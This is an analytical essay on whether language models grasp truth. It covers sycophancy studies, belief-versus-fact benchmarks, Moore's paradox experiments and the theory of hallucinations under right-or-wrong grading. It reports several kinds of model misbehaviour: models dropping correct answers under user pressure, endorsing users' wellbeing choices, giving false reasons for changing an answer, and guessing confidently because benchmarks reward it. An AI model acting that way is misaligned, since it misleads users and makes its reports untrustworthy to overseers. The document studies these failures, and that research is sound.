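In 2023, Laban and colleagues ran the FlipFlop experiment, which *SPINE* (2026) describes as a test of whether a single challenge makes a model abandon its first answer. They tried five wordings of the challenge on ten models, and the models became less accurate after it. *Certainty robustness* describes the explanation that models learn in training to treat a challenge as a sign that they have made an error. Learning this would make some sense, since people tend to ask "Are you sure?" when they suspect a mistake.

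According to Huang and Zhang, the experiment had no control in which the model answered again without a challenge. Without that control, researchers can't separate the effect of the challenge from ordinary inconsistency. On long arithmetic problems, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed about a quarter of its answers when it had to answer again without a challenge.

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, asked eight recent models 200 questions with the models' reasoning turned off. After each first answer, a scripted user pushed a particular alternative answer three times. On simple facts, the models ended up adopting the user's false answer in only 1.3% of conversations.

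Models gave in more often when the user's wrong answer was hard to check. In one kind of puzzle, the model reads a list of clues and has to work out, say, which pet the Dane owns. Models adopted the user's answer in 6.4% of conversations when a single clue ruled it out, and in 48% when ruling it out took 12 or 16 clues.

Yang and colleagues then split the harder puzzles into those a model could usually solve and those it usually couldn't, judging by its first answers in other conversations. Models gave in to the user in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could usually solve, and in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they usually couldn't. Most of the concessions therefore came from models that had no reliable answer. In that position, it is natural to follow someone who sounds certain, though it would be better to admit to not knowing.

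When Yang and colleagues retested Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna with reasoning at its maximum, both models solved nearly all the harder puzzles and no longer gave in on any reasoning question, in 548 and 648 conversations respectively. The figures exclude some of Claude Sonnet 5's attempts at the largest problems, which ran out of space.

The models behaved very differently when the user pushed a personal choice, such as one about their own wellbeing, endorsing it in 77% of conversations. This fits Price's view, which would expect a speaker who understands truth to defend a factual claim and be more relaxed about a matter of taste. But it is weak evidence that the models understand truth, because developers train them to be truthful about facts and have set no similar rule for personal choices. Some of these choices also deserved an objection, since models sometimes offered crisis resources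 and endorsed the choice in the same conversation.

In Yang and colleagues' study, the user's exact words made little difference. Plain repetition persuaded the models in 15% of conversations, and adding fallacies or emotional appeals made it slightly less effective. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that more aggressive challenges produce more agreement. However, its 11 challenges only called the model's answer wrong, with varying force, while Yang and colleagues' user always named an alternative answer. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), when a user disputes a short factual answer, almost all of the effect comes from naming an alternative.

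In Yang and colleagues' experiment, 84% of the final concessions had already appeared after the first push, rather than after repeated pressure. But the conversations had only four turns and followed a script, whereas a persistent person would adapt to what the model said. *SPINE* imitates such a person by writing each challenge in response to the model's last reply, for up to 25 turns.

### Two ways of changing an answer

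A count of changed answers does not distinguish correcting a wrong answer from abandoning a correct one. *Not One Belief* found that empty challenges made models abandon correct answers but did not lead them to fix wrong ones. If that were true of all models, such challenges would only make their answers worse.

Huang and Zhang found that how well answers hold up under questioning depends on the model. They gave models arithmetic problems in which two counters change from round to round, asked whether one of them ends up above a certain number, and then challenged both correct and incorrect answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more likely to give up a wrong answer than a correct one, by 51 percentage points when the user stated the opposite opinion and by 65 when the user mildly disputed the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 was about 17 points more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one when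 the user stated an opinion.

The difference was whether the model recalculated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out new calculations in 15% of its replies when nobody challenged it, and in 70% to 91% under most of the challenges. The great majority of the recalculated answers were correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work. In one reply, it wrote that it would recalculate, showed no calculation, and gave a new wrong value.

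A user challenged both models' answers without giving any evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded by checking its answer, which is what Davidson and Price would look for, while Claude Haiku 4.5 switched to a different answer. The rate of changed answers alone would not have distinguished the two models.

Researchers can also ask a model why it changed its answer, as *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) does at the end of each conversation. If the model dropped a correct answer after a user complained but claims it found an error in its own reasoning, the conversation shows that the claim is false.

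### Evidence against insistence

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, compared how four small open models responded to insistence and to evidence. After a correct answer, the user suggested a wrong one and asked, "Are you sure?" After a wrong answer, the user supplied a reference note, such as the opening of a Wikipedia article. In a third condition, the user presented the content of the note as an opinion. The table shows how often the models changed their answers, averaged over four sets of questions.

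| Model | Dropped a correct answer under pressure | Corrected a wrong answer after a reference note | Corrected it when the note was the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Subtracting the first column from the second gives Qwen3 a discrimination score of about 37 points and Llama 3.1 about −10. These scores are rough because the two columns come from different questions. A model is presumably less likely to change a correct answer than a wrong one, which should make evidence look more effective than it is. On the other hand, the notes for questions about popular misconceptions were not much help, leading to corrections only 7% to 17% of the time.

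Shapira and colleagues tested four much stronger models in a cleaner comparison. They kept the question and the suggested answer the same and changed only the answer's supposed source. The models followed an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt described it as more accurate in the past. When the user and a reliable source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. We would expect this from a system that treats a claim's source as evidence of whether the claim is true.

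The same study tested whether the models were trying to please the user. The prompt said either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both conditions, so the models weren't simply trying to please the user. They seem to have given the user's word too much weight as information. But they could also have learned in training to agree with users, and kept doing it even when the user wouldn't see the answer.

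However, the models that resisted the user best also tended to reject good evidence. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a reliable source's suggestion 27% of the time, which gives a discrimination score of 6 points. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted them 78% and 98% of the time, for a score of 20 points. Claude Opus 5 is much harder to mislead, but on half of the questions the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct, so it must also have rejected many good corrections.

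The 78% is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that models, including Claude Sonnet 5, hardly ever give up simple facts, because Shapira and colleagues used difficult exam questions. For the false suggestions, they chose the wrong option that another model found most plausible. On such questions a model often has little basis for rejecting the user's claim, just as with the puzzles it couldn't solve.

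Attempts to make models less sycophantic often make them more stubborn. When Shapira and colleagues told models not to defer to the user, the models also became less willing to follow reliable sources, although the instruction hadn't mentioned sources. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep its correct answers under pressure. On fact-checking questions, it then gave in 33 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes 54 points less often when given the evidence. Measuring only how often it gave in would have made the training look successful.

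## Do models keep what is true apart from what is believed or said?

If a passenger insists that the ferry leaves at noon but the harbour notice lists ten, a model should answer "ten" when asked when the ferry leaves and "noon" when asked when the passenger thinks it leaves. Someone who always gave the same answer to both questions would lack part of the concept of truth, because they could not describe a person as sincere but mistaken. According to Davidson, recognising one's own past errors requires the same distinction between what is true and what is believed.

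English speakers mark the difference with the verbs "know" and "believe". Someone can believe that a ferry leaves at noon whatever time it leaves, but can know it only if it does leave at noon. Linguists therefore call "know" a factive verb. Suppose a passenger says, "I know the ferry leaves at noon," but a notice shows that it doesn't. An experimenter can ask a model whether the passenger believes that the ferry leaves at noon and whether he knows it. The correct answer is that he believes it but doesn't know it. A model that just repeated his words would answer yes to both questions, and one that just checked the notice would answer no to both.

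### Asking a model what the user believes

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, introduced KaBLE, a test covering knowledge, belief and fact. They started with 1,000 sentences on ten subjects, such as history and medicine. Half are true, and half have been altered to include a false detail. The researchers put each sentence into 13 kinds of question, making 13,000 questions. Some ask whether the sentence is true. In others, a user says "I believe that" followed by the sentence, and asks "Do I believe that?", or asks the same about James or Mary. A third group asks about chains of knowledge, such as whether something is true if James knows that Mary knows it. The model can answer "yes", "no" or "undeterminable".

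The version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025 covers 24 models. According to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify users' erroneous beliefs*, they included GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.7, Llama 3.3, Gemini 2 Flash and DeepSeek R1, all now old.

Nature Asia's press release *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) reports that GPT-4o and later models were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. When the belief was someone else's, the drop was only 1.6%. For older models, the drops were 38.6% for the user's beliefs and 15.5% for someone else's.

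Dolan (2025) reports in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth and belief* that the newer models correctly acknowledged false beliefs 95% of the time when the beliefs belonged to people such as James and Mary, but 62.6% of the time when they belonged to the user. GPT-4o acknowledged 98.2% of the user's true beliefs and 64.4% of the false ones. DeepSeek R1 acknowledged over 90% of the true ones and 14.4% of the false ones.

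The scores for James and Mary are the best evidence of why the models made mistakes. A model that couldn't separate a belief from a fact would make mistakes about James's false beliefs as often as about the user's. The newer models rarely made mistakes about James's, so they could make the distinction but often failed to apply it to the user.

Models did worse when the question was "Do I really believe that?" Adding "really" reduced Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on false beliefs from 94.2% to 63.6%. Dolan reports this as a sign of superficial pattern matching. People also use "really" to ask whether someone is sure, so some hesitation would be reasonable, but Suzgun and colleagues allowed for this in their preprint by accepting "undeterminable" as well as "yes". If the published version used the same rule, only a plain "no" would count as wrong, so hesitation can't explain the drop.

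The researchers also found that models had a poor grasp of "know". When a user claimed to know something false, models rarely pointed out that nobody can know a falsehood. This is weak evidence, because most people would also just say "No, it was 1889" without objecting to the word "know". Questions about chains of knowledge are more informative. If James knows that Mary knows that the ferry leaves at ten, then it leaves at ten. Some models, including Gemini 2 Flash, answered such questions well. But models' explanations were inconsistent, sometimes relying on the fact that knowledge implies truth and sometimes dismissing what James and Mary know as irrelevant.

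### Is the model correcting the user?

The models may have understood the question and chosen to correct the user's mistake. Developers train assistants to be accurate, and someone who has just said "I believe that" hardly needs to ask whether they believe it, so an assistant might reasonably assume they want to know whether they are right. This would also explain why models did better when the belief was James's, since he isn't in the conversation and doesn't need correcting.

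James Zou, the senior author of the KaBLE study, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). He tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT explains that this is a myth and asks for more context. Zou concludes that models lack a consistent picture of the user. The correction is useful, but it doesn't answer his question. ChatGPT could have said, "You believe it's 10%, but that's a myth."

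In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested this explanation on ten openly available models. They repeated the KaBLE question about the user's belief, then added a reminder to answer the question about the belief and not to check facts. The table shows how often seven of the models acknowledged a false belief.

| Model | Original question | With the reminder |
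|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25% | 66% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 33% | 96% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 35% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% | 92% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 85% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97% | 100% |

The average across all ten models rose from about 62% to 93%. Telling the models to check the facts lowered accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 37.2%, averaged over four ways of stating a belief, such as "I think" and "I suppose".

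Nguyen and Salim also changed the verb to "seriously doubt". If a user says "I seriously doubt that" and asks "Do I seriously doubt that?", the answer is yes whether or not the claim is true. But a model that instead judges whether the user is right will say no when the claim is true, because the doubt is then mistaken. The gap should therefore reverse, and it did. The models acknowledged 69.1% of doubts about false claims but 54.4% of doubts about true ones.

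These results support the idea that fact-checking causes the failures, but the models weren't always correcting the user deliberately. In one example, Gemma 3 12B reads a user's false statement about the First Crusade and writes that the question "asks if the statement within it is true." It then finds the errors and answers no. The model has answered a different question from the one it was asked, an error Nguyen and Salim call task confusion. A single reminder usually fixes this, so the models don't seem to lack the distinction between belief and truth.

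The evidence from the reminder has a weakness, because the correct answer to these questions is always "yes". A model that took the reminder as a cue to agree with everything would score 100%. The researchers moved "yes" to second or third place in the list, which rules out a preference for the first option but not for the word "yes". Questions about beliefs the user has denied holding, where the correct answer is "no", would help.

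Another experiment provides some evidence against this explanation. Nguyen and Salim reduced models' attention to the words of the claim while the models wrote an answer. Llama 3.1 8B then acknowledged 71% of false beliefs, up from 59%. When asked whether the false claims were true, it correctly answered no 80% of the time, down from 83%. If it had only become more likely to answer yes, it should have got many more of these wrong. However, the change had little or no effect on most of the other models, and made the smallest one slightly worse.

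Some of the apparent failures may be correct answers. The largest gap between true and false claims, 50 percentage points, was for "I vaguely remember that". But many people use "remember" as a factive verb, like "know". In that usage, nobody can remember the Eiffel Tower being finished in 1925, though they can seem to remember it, and a model that answered no would be right. This doesn't explain the gap for "I am certain that", which was almost as large at 49 points, because people can be certain of things that are false.

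Nguyen and Salim didn't test closed frontier models, and the only 2026 models they tested were four from the Qwen 3.5 family. Three of those four acknowledged no more than 35% of false beliefs without the reminder, so some recent open models still have the problem. The older Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did much better, so size and age alone don't explain the difference.

Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School told Science Media Centre Spain that a system should register the speaker's belief before checking the fact. A doctor whose patient believes that antibiotics cure colds needs to register that belief as well as check it. An assistant that only corrected the patient might never learn why they had stopped taking another medicine.

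### Characters who are mistaken

Psychologists study the same distinction with stories about someone who has a false belief. In one story, David stores wine in the garage and goes out. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. When David comes back, he still thinks the wine is in the garage. Anyone who says he thinks it is in the fridge has given the wine's actual location instead of David's belief.

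*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models* (2026) summarises a long dispute about such tests. Kosinski reported that GPT models solved the standard versions about as well as young children. Ullman then found that performance collapsed when he made small changes to the stories, even though these wouldn't change a person's answer. The models may therefore have relied partly on patterns from familiar stories.

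Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, used 192 passages based on 12 scenarios written for an earlier study. In half of the passages, a character was absent when someone moved an object, and in the other half the character was present. They measured whether a model gave a higher probability to the object's old location or its new one as the next word.

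Of the 41 open models tested, 14 were reliably sensitive to whether the character had seen the move. The best models were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. The average across all models was 56.4%, and guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose by about 8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in model size. Seven larger models were also tested, and all were sensitive to what the character knew, but none scored above 73.4%.

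These results are much weaker than the 95% for James and Mary in KaBLE, but the task is harder. In KaBLE, the question states what James believes, while here the model has to infer David's belief from what he saw. The models were also fairly small and old, and the test used their next-word probabilities without letting them reason first. The study is therefore a poor guide to what the strongest current models can do. It does show that training on text can produce some sensitivity to false beliefs, even in far smaller models.

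Both people and models were also more likely to choose the old location when the last sentence began "David thinks the wine is in the" than when it began "David looks for the wine in the". "Thinks" seems to hint that David is wrong. The size of the effect in people was near the middle of the range for models. Trott and colleagues suggest that a model could learn this hint from how writers use "thinks", but only if it had also learned something about how likely the reported claims were to be true.

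### Sentences that can be true but sound absurd

The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out in 1942 that it would be absurd for anyone to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Yet both halves of the sentence can be true at once, since it often rains without a particular person believing it. It would not be absurd to say "It is raining, but she doesn't believe that it is."

Moore's paradox concerns sentences like "It is raining, but I don't believe it." The usual explanation of why this sounds absurd is that the speaker presents herself as believing that it is raining by asserting it, then denies that she believes it. Her claims about the weather and her own mind are consistent, but she undermines her own assertion. If she is only reading "It is raining" from a worksheet, she can add that she doesn't believe it without absurdity. To handle both cases correctly, a model has to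 distinguish whether a sentence could be true from whether someone could sensibly assert it.

Zheng and colleagues tested 12 models: 11 open models from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families, and Claude Haiku 5.5. They wrote three sentences about each of 200 everyday claims. For the claim that a side gate is closed, these were:

- "The side gate is closed, but that's okay."
- "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that."
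- "The side gate is closed, but it isn't."

The models read that a woman named Robin had sincerely said one of these sentences, and judged whether it made sense. Every model except Claude Haiku 5.5 with reasoning turned on accepted the first kind most often, the contradiction least often, and Moore's sentences in between. People rank the sentences in the same order. Rewording the second half, or inserting other material between the halves, generally didn't make the models accept Moore's sentences more often, so they weren't just recognising a fixed phrase.

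The researchers then kept the sentence the same but changed the situation. A teacher asks each student to read a sentence aloud from a worksheet and add a comment. Robin reads "The side gate is closed" and adds "but I don't believe that." With reasoning turned on, the models accepted this 53 percentage points more often than when Robin was making the claim herself. Without reasoning, the increase was 40 points.

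A classroom might make any odd remark seem more acceptable, so in a control Robin says "It's my turn, but I don't believe that" in the same classroom. She isn't reading the first half, so the remark should remain absurd. Acceptance fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 points without it. The models were therefore mostly responding to whether Robin was reading or asserting. The test based on Dummett relies on the same distinction.

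### What a speaker would say and what a listener infers

Zheng and colleagues also tested how the models reached these judgements. People often interpret a remark by asking what would lead someone to make it. If a model does this, its judgements as a listener should follow from its own view of what speakers say. The researchers therefore questioned each model in both directions:

1. For the speaker test, they described Robin's situation and asked how likely she was to make each of four remarks.
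2. For the listener test, they told the model which remark Robin had made and asked how likely she was to be in each of 12 situations.

Suppose Robin is about to cross a glass skywalk. She has seen the inspection results and watched people cross safely, but she still feels that the glass will give way, and she doesn't believe the skywalk is safe. She could say that it is safe, that it isn't safe, that she doesn't know, or "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that."

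Philosophers disagree about what Robin may properly say. On one view, people should assert only what they believe, so she may say that the skywalk isn't safe. On another, they should assert only what they have good grounds for, so she may say that it is safe, and even add that she doesn't believe it. In the speaker test, most models gave answers that fit the first view. They predicted that Robin would say the skywalk wasn't safe, and ruled out the sentence "The skywalk is safe, but I don't believe that."

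In the listener test, the researchers told the models that Robin had said exactly this sentence. Most of the models that had ruled the sentence out now answered that she might well be in a situation like the one on the skywalk, which they should have excluded if they were applying their own view of speakers. With reasoning turned on, the models accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations they should have excluded, depending on the model family. Without reasoning, they accepted between 2% and 34%.

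The researchers examined 1,741 passages of the models' reasoning to find out what they were doing instead. In 70% of the passages where the models had no information about Robin's situation, they rejected the sentence by applying a rule, either that this was Moore's paradox or that sincere assertion implies belief. When the models knew that she was on the skywalk or reading aloud, they usually accepted the sentence by interpreting it another way. In all the passages, the models never used Robin's evidence and beliefs to work out what she could say. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, not as a requirement on speakers.

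### Is it only a recalled rule?

Moore's paradox was evidently in the models' training data. In the reasoning of the Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5, Moore's name appeared in more than 89% of the passages that the researchers checked for it. This weakens the evidence from the ranking, because a model could memorise that such sentences are odd without understanding why.

But the conclusion that the models know only a fact about sentences is too strong. About half of the passages stated the principle that sincere assertion implies belief, which is about speakers and is also the standard explanation of the paradox. A model that applies this principle when Robin makes a claim, and drops it when she reads aloud, is responding to what she is doing with the words. People also learn rules about what others can sensibly say, rather than working them out each time. This leaves open whether recalling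 a rule can amount to understanding.

The mismatch between speakers and listeners is also hard to interpret. Suppose a frightened person on a skywalk would say Moore's sentence three times in a hundred, and people in most other situations would almost never say it. It would be sensible to predict that Robin won't say it on the skywalk. But if she does say it, her being on a skywalk is one of the better explanations. The researchers treated very low ratings in the speaker test as meaning that Robin would never say the sentence, so some of the mismatches may come from that simplification. It probably can't explain all of them, because the 12 situations included reading aloud and teasing a friend, which account for the remark at least as well.

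Zheng and colleagues didn't give people the speaker and listener tests, so the models' results can't be compared with human ones. People might also predict that Robin would say the skywalk isn't safe, then think of someone like her when they hear the odd sentence. The study included only one proprietary model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and the researchers warn that larger ones may behave differently. They also warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

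Less famous examples would reduce the role of memory. Zheng and colleagues suggest testing other speech acts, such as promises. A harbour clerk could tell a passenger, "I promise to hold the ferry for you, but I don't intend to." The model would have to reject this when the clerk is speaking for herself but accept it when she is rehearsing a line for a play. Recognising the sentence as a form of Moore's paradox would be little help in distinguishing the two cases.

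## If models understand truth, why do they state falsehoods?

A person asked for a stranger's birthday will say that they don't know it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

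Nobody had pressed the model to give a date, so this was a hallucination and not a lie. There are three possible diagnoses:

- **Ignorance:** the model had never learned the date.
- **Failure to use a fact:** the model had learned the date but didn't produce it.
- **Indifference:** it made no difference to the model's answer whether the date was right.

People who understand truth are often ignorant or careless. Only indifference would be evidence that the concept is missing.

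### How often current models are wrong

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an independent test from October 2026, covers facts from fields such as law, health and software engineering. It measures how often a model is right, and also calculates a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong + partial + declined)

This rate excludes right answers. A model that got 90 questions right and 10 wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%. One that got 10 right and 9 wrong and declined the other 81 would have a rate of 10%, although nearly half of its answers were false.

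The table compares Claude Fable 5.1, which gave the most right answers, with Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the best net score (the share right minus the share wrong). Some of the figures are calculated from the published ones and rounded.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | about 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

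Claude Fable 5.1 answered somewhat more questions correctly, but the models differed more in how they responded when they lacked the answer. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Its net score was outside the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly and declined or only partly answered about half.

A model that knows very little can also get a very low rate by declining to answer. On an older set of questions from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, presumably because it declined nearly all of them. GPT-6 Astra had the best net score on that set, 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1.

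When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate among the leading models, at 28%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was over three times as high. Google's newest models have rates of 11% or less. The questions have changed since the launch, but that probably doesn't explain all of the drop. How often a model makes things up seems to depend a good deal on how its developers train it.

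### Why learning from text leaves errors

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that pre-training would produce false statements even if every document in the training text were true. The argument runs as follows:

1. Pre-training teaches a model how probable each statement is in documents like those it has read.
2. Anyone could use these probabilities to sort statements into valid and invalid ones, by counting a statement as valid if its probability is above some threshold.
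3. Suppose we test this sorting on a mixture of half true statements from the documents and half random falsehoods. The more often the sorting goes wrong, the more often the model must generate errors.
4. Some facts can't be sorted, because they follow no pattern. A model can learn to spell from examples, but other people's birthdays don't help it to work out Kalai's. If the text never mentions his, there are 365 plausible dates and 364 of them are wrong.

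The exact relationship is:

error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − V/E − δ

V/E, the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones, is tiny for birthdays. The last term, δ, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the documents at the threshold. Pre-training tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be very bad at predicting text.

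Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's to estimate how often a model will face facts that weren't in its training text. If many of the items in a sample appear only once, the sample probably missed many others. The share of items that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. So if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect a pre-trained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The birthdays that appear once matter because they indicate how many others the model has never read, not because the model forgets them.

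This explains why models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong. It explains invented references less well, because books and articles are usually mentioned in many places. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does.

The theorem holds for any system that fits its probabilities to text, whether or not the system understands anything. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier version of the theory, a "fact" is anything that the documents could contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something that isn't in Wikipedia, even if it's true. We can't infer from the theorem that models lack the concept of truth, because a person who had to imitate obituaries of strangers would make the same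 mistakes.

The theorem also covers only pre-trained models. A program that answered from a fixed list and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, and post-training could in principle teach an assistant to decline whenever it was unsure.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models for the guessing that remains after post-training. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model is 60% sure that the ferry leaves at ten. If it answers, its expected score is:

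0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6

Declining scores 0, so it should guess. It should guess even if it is only 1% sure. Now suppose that a wrong answer costs three points:

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6

Declining to answer is now better. In general, if a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). A penalty of 3 makes the threshold 75%, and a penalty of 9 makes it 90%.

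The choice of penalty can reverse the ranking of models. With no penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 beats Gemini 4 Carbon 68 to 59 on the October test. With a penalty of 1, which Artificial Analysis uses for its net score, Claude loses 46 to 54. With a penalty of 3, Claude would score about 2 and Gemini about 45, although both models might decline more questions if they were told about the penalty.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth gave only partial credit. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than the company's GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost everything and got over three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors. When the instructions told both models to make their best guess,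 GPT-5-mini was more accurate, which shows that it had been withholding some correct answers.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, adds that tests contribute to hallucinations indirectly, by influencing which models and training methods developers choose. This is plausible, but the experiments used finished models, so they don't show how much the grading contributed. The gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon suggests that developers can make quite different choices despite facing the same tests.

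A student who bluffs in an exam knows that the answer may be false. If models also guess because guessing is rewarded, they could give wrong answers and still understand truth. To find out whether models resemble the student, we need evidence that they can tell guesses from knowledge.

### Telling ignorance from a failure to use a fact

One way to identify a guess is to ask the question again. Kalai and colleagues had four models, all from 2025, answer each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The table shows the results, with the wrong answers calculated from the published scores.

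| Model | Right, answering once | Wrong, answering once | Right, after the check | Wrong, after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

For the first three models, the check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers but only 14% to 27% of the right ones. Most of their errors were therefore unstable, like the three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave. A model that gives a different answer each time probably has no belief about the matter. The errors that remained after the check are more likely to be false beliefs, perhaps learned from documents that were wrong.

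A model can also give unstable answers when it could work out the truth but doesn't. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts. V3 probably receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and found the single D. This suggests that V3's mistake didn't come from lacking the word's spelling.

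An experimenter can test whether a model lacks a fact or fails to use it by giving the model time to reason or rephrasing the question. If the model then answers correctly and does so reliably, it knew the fact but failed to use it. Minerva's errors about presupposed falsehoods were mostly of this kind, as were the errors that models corrected after the word "Wait". If the answers keep changing and improve only when the experimenter supplies the fact, the model probably didn't know it.

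### Confidence and calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 75% confidence for each of 200 answers, about 150 of them should be correct. Freiberger (2025), in *Talking about truth with ChatGPT*, asked ChatGPT for the capital of Equatorial Guinea. ChatGPT answered Malabo, with a stated confidence of 99%, and explained that the country was moving its capital to Ciudad de la Paz.

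Calibration is different from accuracy. A model that is usually guessing can still be calibrated if it reports low confidence, and even a knowledgeable model is badly calibrated if it is certain of everything. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster would be calibrated if they gave a 30% chance of rain every morning without looking at the sky. So experimenters also have to check that a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones.

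Freiberger reports that Sinead Williamson, a researcher at Apple, considers language models well calibrated on the whole. Post-training can make them less so. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's probabilities matched its accuracy closely after pre-training but less closely after reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

Kalai and colleagues tested whether models act on their confidence by telling the four models in the table above how each question would be scored. When the penalty for a wrong answer was 1, the models' net scores rose, for example from 0.05 to 0.18 for GPT-5 and from 0.02 to 0.22 for Grok 4. Declining questions at random would have moved the scores towards zero, because the models would have lost right and wrong answers in equal proportion. The models must therefore have had some idea of which answers were likely to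 be wrong.

The models either didn't have a very good idea of how likely their answers were to be right, or didn't act on it enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. These scores are compatible with Williamson's view, since a model could give sensible percentages when asked for them and still answer questions it should decline. But they show that these models relied too much on answers they had good reason to doubt.

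Williamson and her colleagues also found a limit to what models can report. They tested whether 20 models could describe in words the range of answers they might have given, and concluded that none could do it properly. A model's summary would mention alternatives, but not the ones to which it gave some probability. So a model that can report being only 40% sure of its answer may still be unable to report which other answers it might have given.

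These results are reasonably good evidence that models distinguish what is likely from what is true. A system that treated its most probable answer as true would have no reason to use a threshold. However, the models were told to consider how likely they were to be right. Most users give no such instruction, and critics who accuse models of not caring about the truth are describing ordinary use.

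### The argument that ChatGPT is bullshit

Harry Frankfurt's bullshitter is indifferent to truth. According to the passage of Frankfurt's essay quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, he misrepresents what he is up to. He may not be trying to mislead anyone about the facts, or even about his own beliefs. For example, a politician who praises the founding fathers in a speech may only want to seem patriotic, without caring whether the praise is accurate.

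Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, apply this idea to language models. Their central argument is roughly this:

1. Developers design language models to produce text that looks as if it states truths. They don't design them to represent the world accurately.
2. The programs themselves can't be concerned with truth.
3. Anything that a speaker produces without concern for truth is bullshit.
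4. So the output of language models is bullshit.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that "lying" and "hallucinating" are both the wrong words for a model's errors, because each implies some concern with truth that has gone wrong. On this view, a model does the same thing when it gives the right date as when it gives a wrong one, so evidence that models have become more accurate doesn't refute the argument.

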